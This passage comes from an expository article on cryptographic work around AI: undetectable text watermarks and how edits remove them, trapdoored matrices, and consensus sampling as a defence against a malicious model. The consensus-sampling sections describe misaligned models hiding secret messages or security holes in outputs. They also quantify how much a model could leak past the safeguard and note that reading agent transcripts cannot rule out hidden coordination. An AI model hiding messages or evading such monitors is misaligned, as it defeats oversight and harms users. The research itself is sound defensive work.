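| Marked, p = 0.5 | 677 | 277 |
| Marked, p = 0.99 | 422 | 22 |
| Marked, p = 1 | 400 | 0 |

The total for unmarked text has a standard deviation of 20. If the detector flags totals above 500, it flags about two in a million unmarked texts and almost never misses marked text with p = 0.5. But it misses more than 99.9% of marked texts with p = 0.99, because an excess of 22 is only about one standard deviation. Longer texts are easier to detect because the excess grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. An excess of five standard deviations takes about 50 bits at p = 0.5 and about 8,000 at p = 0.99. At p = 1 the model has no choice to make, so the watermark can't be detected in a text of any length.

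Real prose is much closer to the predictable case. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) put its entropy at about one bit per word. If each word is one 17-bit token, 400 bits cover only 24 words and the expected excess is about 16. Reaching five standard deviations would take roughly 900 words, although a more compact binary encoding of tokens would lower that number. Entropy also varies with the task. The 2023 slides compare an essay with a mathematical proof, where the model often has little choice about what comes next.

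No scheme can avoid this problem. If a response has t bits of empirical entropy, the model gives it about once in $2^t$ attempts. A user who sends the same prompt to both systems many more times than that can compare how often the response appears. To mark such responses, a sound scheme has to change how often some of them appear, and the user will notice the change. Tens of thousands of queries are plenty for 10 bits, but nobody could make enough queries for 128 bits.

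### Where the random numbers come from

So far the scheme is safe for only one response. If the model used the same list of numbers every time, it would give the same answer whenever a user repeated a prompt. The model needs new numbers for each response, and the detector must be able to compute them from the text alone.

The solution is to start each response with ordinary randomness and no watermark. The model tracks the empirical entropy of what it has written and, once this reaches λ bits, uses the opening passage as a seed. It computes the number for each later bit by feeding the seed and the bit's position into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Two responses use the same numbers only if they open with the same seed, and the chance that a new response repeats a given earlier seed is at most $2^{-\lambda}$. With 40-bit seeds,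 as in one example in the slides, a user who collected a million responses could have up to a 45% chance of seeing a repeat. With 128 bits, the chance is below one in $10^{26}$.

Scott Aaronson had proposed a similar watermark in 2022, but it was undetectable only if no two responses shared a passage of a certain length. A user can easily force such repeats with the right prompts. The 2023 scheme stays undetectable for every model and every set of prompts because it waits for enough entropy in the response instead of counting tokens. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Some such assumption is necessary, because a user with unlimited time could try every key.

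The detector has no record of where the seed ended, so it tries every possible end point. This gives unmarked text many chances to score highly by luck, so the threshold has to be higher. The detector flags a text if some choice of seed gives the n bits after it a total above $n+\lambda\sqrt n$. The threshold of 500 in the example corresponds to λ = 5, while a secure key is many times longer and needs much more text. For a response of L bits, the theorem guarantees detection once the empirical entropy reaches a constant times $\lambda\sqrt L$. The paper also describes a simpler scheme that needs only about 6λ bits whatever the length, but it sometimes flags unmarked text and can take a very long time to produce a response. The paper left open whether one scheme could combine the advantages of both.

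A second version of the scheme also works on excerpts. It divides the response into blocks and uses each block as the seed for the next, so the detector needs only a passage long enough to contain two consecutive blocks.

A watermark indicates only that the model wrote the text, but in 2024 Zamir showed that a model's responses can also carry longer hidden messages that nobody without the key can detect.

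### Surviving edits

The main weakness of the 2023 scheme is that paraphrasing or translating the text can erase the watermark. If someone replaces a word in the seed, the detector computes unrelated numbers, and the score drops to what unmarked text would get. At one bit of entropy per word, a 128-bit seed is about 128 words long, and all of them have to stay intact. Shorter seeds would survive more editing but repeat sooner. Random 20-bit seeds start to repeat after about a thousand responses.

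In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) got rid of the seed. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can recover it even if some bits arrive wrong. This redundancy normally gives the encoded strings, called codewords, a pattern that anyone can find. In a pseudorandom code, codewords look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise one even after many of its bits have changed.

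In their construction, the key is a secret list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions, and in a perfect codeword the bits at those positions add up to an even number. The encoder picks a random string that passes all the checks, then flips some of its bits at random. The damaged codeword still passes more checks than a truly random string, which passes about half. Suppose each check covers 10 positions and 10% of the bits are flipped. The damaged codeword passes each check with probability $(1+0.8^{10})/2$, or about 55%. Out of 10,000 checks, a random string passes about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and the damaged codeword passes about 5,537.

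To write a response, the model biases each bit towards the corresponding bit of a fresh codeword, as far as its own probabilities allow. If the model would normally output 1 with probability 0.3, for example, it can output 1 with probability 0.6 when the codeword bit is 1 and never when it is 0. The codeword bit looks like a fair coin toss to anyone without the key, so a 1 still appears 30% of the time. When the next bit is nearly certain, the codeword has little effect on it and the detector has to tolerate more errors, so this scheme also needs entropy.

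The resulting watermark is undetectable and survives random substitutions of any fixed proportion of the bits below one half. If the text repeats few words, it also survives random deletions of any fixed proportion below 100%. This robustness requires stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. The main one concerns learning parity with noise, the problem of recovering a secret string from many random sums of its bits when some of the sums are wrong. Christ and Gunn must either assume that this problem is hard even for attackers with more than polynomial time or add a second assumption. They corrected their first version after a conference reviewer pointed out that a known result broke the second assumption for the values they had chosen. They also repaired a gap in the proof of robustness, and the main results still hold after both changes.

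### How much removal a watermark can withstand

No watermark can survive every attempt to remove it, since a sufficiently skilled adversary can write the text without the model. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved in 2023 that a user with fairly strong access to the model can always obtain unmarked text from an undetectable scheme, but they estimated that an unmarked response of 8,000 tokens from GPT-4 would cost about $960 instead of $0.48. According to a summary by Christ, Golowich and colleagues, other researchers later proved more broadly that no watermark of any kind can be permanent if the adversary can turn any response into a random one of equal quality. Researchers therefore try to guarantee that a watermark survives a limited amount of editing.

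Christ, Golowich and colleagues made the largest advance on this in 2025. Earlier pseudorandom codes could handle adversarial insertions and deletions only if the text had unrealistically high entropy. Attackers could also distinguish all of those codes from random strings in about $n^{\log n}$ time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The new code starts from a standard error-correcting code, secretly shuffles the positions, relabels the symbols at each position and adds noise. It gives the first undetectable text watermark that survives a fixed rate of arbitrary edits, even by an editor who knows the key, when each token has only a fixed amount of entropy.

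However, the guaranteed rate may be tiny. It is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides the rate by about 128. The proof also relies on a new conjecture that the shuffled, relabelled and noisy codewords are pseudorandom. The authors show that omitting the shuffling, the relabelling or the noise would make the conjecture false in general.

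In April 2026, *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* by Mazor, Morgan and Pass presented a watermark that tolerates a much higher rate of edits, though of a weaker kind. It survives the random replacement of almost half the tokens, even if only a fixed fraction of the tokens have at least one bit of entropy. They use essentially the same assumption as Christ and Gunn.

These guarantees apply as keys and texts grow, and they can fail at practical sizes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found that Christ and Gunn's original codes fall short of their claimed security at every practical size and that real model text has too little entropy for them. Images are more promising, since pseudorandom codes have produced the first provably undetectable watermark for an image model, according to *Ideal Attribution and Faithful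 Watermarks for Language Models* (2025).

Other recent work deals with misuse of watermarks. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) adds digital signatures, which stop people from falsely attributing text to a model. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) lets a company issue keys that work only on certain kinds of output. For example, a conference could give each area chair a key for submissions in that chair's field, and the key would reveal nothing about other submissions.

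### Watermarks in commercial use

Companies now watermark text on a large scale, but none is known to use a scheme that meets the 2023 definition. Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarking for its Gemini app in May 2024. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the system, SynthID-Text, and report a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses that showed no loss of quality. In their experiments, the seed is the last four tokens combined with the key. An edit therefore removes evidence from only the next few tokens, but the same four tokens often recur in other responses and produce the same random numbers. The researchers configured the system so that any single response has the same distribution as the original model's, and they acknowledge that responses taken together become somewhat less varied. This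 guarantee is weaker than undetectability, which has to hold however many responses a user collects.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers to mark generated text. Later that month, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. It warns that the watermark leaves little signal in short passages, factual statements and most computer code, for the same reason that there is little signal when p = 0.99.

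OpenAI followed in October with a system called textGrain, for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU and optional for API customers worldwide, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a target of 1% false positives, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. At a 1% false positive rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written by humans would wrongly flag about 100.

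## Faster algorithms from cryptography and safer outputs from several models, 2025 to 2026

The backdoor and watermark papers use cryptography to hide something from an observer. In 2025 Zamir used the same ideas for two other purposes. With Vinod Vaikuntanathan, his co-author on the backdoor paper, he showed that cryptography can make ordinary algorithms faster, even when nothing needs to be kept secret. With Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Yael Kalai of MIT, he then designed a way to combine several AI models that limits the harm a dishonest one can do, even if nobody can recognise its harmful outputs.

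### Matrices with a hidden shortcut

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with n rows and n columns by a vector (a list of n numbers) normally takes $n^2$ multiplications. Many algorithms multiply their data by a random matrix, for example to shorten long vectors while roughly preserving the distances between them. Nearly all matrices have no shortcut for this multiplication, because a fast program for a matrix would amount to a short description of it, and there are far more matrices than short programs. There are $2^{100{,}000{,}000}$ matrices of zeros and ones with 10,000 rows and columns.

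Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2025), in *Improving Algorithmic Efficiency using Cryptography*, avoid this obstacle with trapdoored matrices, which look random but can be multiplied by a vector quickly using a secret key. An efficient procedure generates a matrix M together with the trapdoor, a small circuit C that computes Mv for every vector v. Without C, M is computationally indistinguishable from a uniformly random matrix.

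An algorithm that needs a random matrix can use a trapdoored one instead, for the same reason that an undetectable watermark cannot make text measurably worse. If the algorithm gave wrong answers noticeably more often with trapdoored matrices, someone without the key could use those errors to tell them from random ones. The argument assumes that wrong answers can be recognised efficiently and that the input does not depend on the key. The person running the algorithm can know the key, because the algorithm uses it only to multiply and gets the same products as it would without it.

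The basic construction is

$$M = AB + E,$$

where A is a random matrix with n rows and only k columns, B is a random matrix with k rows and n columns, and E is zero except for a few random entries. The key consists of A, B and E. To compute Mv, its holder multiplies v by B, multiplies the short result by A, and adds Ev. If n is 10,000, k is 100 and E has 100 non-zero entries per row, each of these three products takes a million multiplications. The total is about 3 million, compared with 100 million for the ordinary method.

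Without E, anyone could recognise the matrix by computing its rank, which would be at most 100, while a random matrix of this size has a rank close to 10,000. Each column of M is a list of linear equations in k unknowns, a few of them wrong. The noise in E hides the low rank if learning parity with noise is hard, which is the main assumption behind Christ and Gunn's watermarking code, extended here to number systems with more than two elements.

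The numbers in the example illustrate the amount of computation but are too small to be secure. With 100 unknowns and 1% of the equations wrong, an attacker who picks 100 equations at random avoids every wrong one about 37% of the time and can then solve for the secret. To stop this attack, the noise rate has to be well above $(\log k)/k$. With that much noise, the best choice of k is around $\sqrt n$, and a multiplication takes about $n^{1.5}$ steps. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir reduce the number of steps by cutting A and B into small square blocks and making each block a trapdoored matrix too. Repeating this brings the time down to $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, or to n times a power of log n under a stronger version of the assumption.

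### Uses of the shortcut

The paper's most striking application corrects programs that multiply two matrices but often make mistakes. Suppose the entries are zeros and ones, and a program gets on average 51% of the product's entries right on random inputs, where coin tosses would get 50%. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir turn this program into one that multiplies any pair of matrices exactly, with high probability and in almost the same time. Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu had already done this without a cryptographic assumption, but their method needed a lot of preparation for each matrix size. The paper also gives the first such conversions for inverting a matrix, solving a system of linear equations and computing a determinant. Another application speeds up classification models when they are in use.

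Pillai, Smith and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *On the Pseudo-Mixing of Kac's Walk*, give a simple example of how such a conversion works, for matrices that represent rotations. Someone wants the product AB but has only a program that sometimes multiplies random rotations correctly. They generate three trapdoored rotations and give the program the disguised matrices

$$M_1 A M_2 \quad\text{and}\quad M_2^{-1} B M_3 .$$

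Both disguised matrices look random, so the program cannot do much worse on them than on truly random inputs. If it answers correctly, the result is $M_1ABM_3$, and multiplying by the inverses of $M_1$ and $M_3$ gives $AB$. A known test checks the program's answer in about $n^2$ steps, so the user can try again after a mistake. With ordinary random matrices, disguising $A$ and $B$ would itself require several full matrix multiplications, the task the user needed help with.

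Mark Braverman and Stephen Newman of Princeton independently found nearly the same construction while working on privacy. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, consider a client who wants a powerful server to compute Av without learning A or v. The client hides them by adding a pseudorandom matrix A′ and a pseudorandom vector v′, and the server multiplies the disguised versions. The client recovers the answer from

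$$Av=(A+A')(v+v')-A'(v+v')-Av'.$$

A trapdoor makes it fast to multiply by A′, and a similar trick supplies v′ together with Av′. In the main case, the server does little more work than it would without privacy. A hospital could use such a method to process medical records on rented hardware. General-purpose encryption that allows computation on hidden data currently requires several orders of magnitude more work than ordinary computation.

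### Later constructions

The basic construction does not work over the real numbers, so Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proposed a different one. It repeatedly picks two rows of a matrix at random and rotates them by a random angle, a process called Kac's walk. The key is the list of rotations. Someone who has it can replay the rotations to multiply by the matrix, or undo them in reverse order to multiply by its inverse. The matrix takes about $n^2$ steps to become statistically close to a random rotation, but Vaikuntanathan and Zamir conjecture that it is computationally indistinguishable from one after $n$ times a power of $\log n$ steps.

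Pillai and colleagues support this conjecture by proving that one broad family of tests, low-degree polynomials in the matrix's entries, cannot distinguish the two after roughly that many steps. No one can currently prove the full conjecture, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

Over finite number systems, the original construction gave no fast way to multiply by a matrix's inverse. Hhan and Lee (2026), in *Trapdoored Clifford Operators and Applications*, found one, along with a fast way to compute the determinant, under a more structured version of the noise assumption. They then built a quantum counterpart for Clifford operators, a class of operations that quantum computing uses for error correction and hardware testing. They disclose that ChatGPT generated many of the constructions and proofs.

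Speed is still a problem because the noise-based constructions take longer to run at higher security levels. Braverman, Jain and Newman (2026), in *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*, study a simpler method that repeatedly adds a random multiple of one row to another. Katerina Sotiraki proposed this method in 2016, along with a weaker form of the trapdoored matrix. Braverman and colleagues prove that, over extremely large number systems, any small set of entries chosen in advance looks random after about n log n steps. This rules out attacks that read only those entries, but it is still a conjecture that the whole matrix is pseudorandom.

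### Harms that inspection cannot find

Zamir's work with the Kalais began with a safety problem related to his 2024 paper on hidden messages. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could hide a secret in an ordinary-looking picture or a security hole in a long program. For some methods of hiding, no efficient inspection of the output can reveal the harm.

But the models' probabilities can reveal an encoded message. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025), Adam Kalai pointed out that a person cannot look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they would have been to draw exactly that cat. A generative model can compute this probability for any output by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. If one model encodes a particular message in a picture, it will give that picture a much higher probability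 than models that are not encoding the message.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) therefore release an output only when enough models assign it similar probabilities. They build on a method that Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak developed in 2023 to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. The new method may discard a brilliant answer that only one model would give, but they accept this because the most impressive model could also be the malicious one. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST had approved and that turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

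### How consensus sampling works

The algorithm takes k models, a number s of them that the user believes are safe, and a number of rounds R. It does not need to know which models are safe. For a given prompt, each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Ask every model for its probability of producing y.
3. Release y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k. Otherwise, discard it.

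If R rounds pass without a release, the algorithm abstains, which means it gives no answer.

Suppose k = 3, s = 2 and R = 5, and the possible outputs are A and B, which are harmless, and X, which is unsafe. One honest model assigns A, B and X probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and the other assigns 0.399, 0.6 and 0.001. The third model is malicious and always outputs X. A randomly chosen model would output X about a third of the time.

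| Output | Chance of drawing it in a round | Chance of then releasing it | Chance of release within five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.599 | 0.460 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.599 | 0.460 |
| X | 0.334 | 0.003 | 0.0023 |

The algorithm abstains with the remaining probability of 0.078. The malicious model repeatedly outputs X, but the two smallest probabilities for X are both 0.001, so the algorithm almost always discards it.

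The general guarantee concerns any set U of unsafe outputs, which nobody has to be able to identify. If $p_i(U)$ is the probability that model i produces something in U, the algorithm's own probability $q(U)$ satisfies

$$q(U)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U)$$

for every group S of s models, including the safest ones. In the example the bound is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005.

The proof starts with the chance of drawing an output y in a round, which is the average of all k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying by the chance of release cancels this average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. This is at most the average over the models in S, whichever s models S contains. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the chance of releasing an unsafe output in one round is at most the average risk of S, so the chance over R rounds is at most R times that. Anastasiia Struss corrected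 a mistake in the paper's proof of this theorem.

The proof relies on no computational assumptions, so it holds even if the malicious model is far more intelligent than its overseers. Kalai and colleagues also show that the algorithm gives such a model very little influence. The algorithm has the same effect as drawing R samples from the safe models and letting the other models choose one or none. That choice carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of information, or about 2.6 bits when R = 5.

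The algorithm limits risk by sometimes abstaining, which happens when none of its R rounds releases an output. If each round releases one with probability Z, the chance of abstaining is $(1-Z)^R$. In the example, Z is 0.4 and R is 5, so the chance is $0.6^5$, or about 0.078. More rounds make an answer more likely but loosen the risk bound. The paper proves that no other method can do better on both abstention and risk if it has to guard against the worst choice of which s models are safe.

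### Two experiments

The first experiment used random 64-bit strings instead of a language model. Two sources were safe, and the third hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. In 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones, as the theorem predicts. A string from a safe source contains a given one-bit secret half the time by chance, so there is little to suppress, but it contains a given 16-bit secret only once in 65,536 times.

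The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third used Zamir's 2024 scheme to hide a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image. The matching decoder recovered the number from all 150 of these images. The researchers then ran consensus sampling on 30 prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow".

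| Rounds (R) | Abstentions expected from the formula | Abstentions observed | Images released with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 6% | 0% | 0 |

The formula gives these percentages because the two ordinary sources assign any normal image the same probability p and the third assigns it zero. The average of the two smallest probabilities is therefore p/2, so each round releases an image about half the time.

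With only thirty prompts, the results are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, because both honest sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly, while the dishonest source stood out by giving its own image a probability of one. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a sanity check that the algorithm works on real image models.

### When the guarantee is useful

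The user has to be right about how many models are safe. If two of the three models in the example always gave X, the algorithm would release X about 97% of the time. The method therefore suits harms that are unlikely to affect several models at once. To exploit a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models, and the user would not have to detect any of the backdoors. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are harder to handle because some work on many models.

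Safe models must also be very unlikely to cause the harm. Adam Kalai gave the example of models with a 5% chance of being jailbroken, where a tenfold increase would make the bound useless. He expects an aligned model to be far less likely to hide a message or plant a vulnerability, so a tenfold increase would matter little in those cases.

Even a small risk adds up over many responses. In the example, someone who collected 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of receiving X at least once. The leakage bound of 2.6 bits per response would also allow a malicious model to reveal a 20-digit card number over 26 responses.

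The greatest practical obstacle is that safe models may rarely agree. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any of them gives to that output. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which multiplies the risk bound by 44. For long texts, the overlap between independently trained models can be exponentially small, and Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

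Kalai and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that have short or tightly specified answers, such as yes/no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer outputs, a small model that is too weak to hide anything could write the answer using hints from several large models. The user can also make the algorithm accept outputs up to $2^L$ times as often, but this multiplies the risk bound by $2^L$.

Other researchers have begun to adapt the method. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a similar rule to each token instead of to whole outputs, so that a model trained on other models' text does not pick up their hidden traits. Its stricter version often abstained because the two reference models shared no possible next token. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2026) argues that the original algorithm is highly vulnerable to malicious manipulation of the unsafe models, and proposes a variant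 that never abstains. Such a variant cannot give the original guarantee in every case. Kalai and colleagues prove that a method that always answers must allow a risk factor of at least 1/Z. This bound is 2.5 in the example but grows without limit as the models' agreement disappears.

### A turn towards AI safety

Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend consensus sampling to long interactions, including those between AI agents. Zamir and Vaikuntanathan showed in a 2026 paper that reading the transcripts of conversations between such agents is not enough to rule out hidden coordination.

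Zamir now has funding specifically for work on AI safety. The consensus sampling paper acknowledges a grant from the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025. In its first round, the fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the Institute's page *The Alignment Project*.

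Zamir's descriptions of his own work have also changed. In November 2025 his home page still listed his interests as algorithms, data structures, combinatorics and graph theory. One version of his Foresight Institute profile adds cryptography and "foundations of (provable) AI safety."
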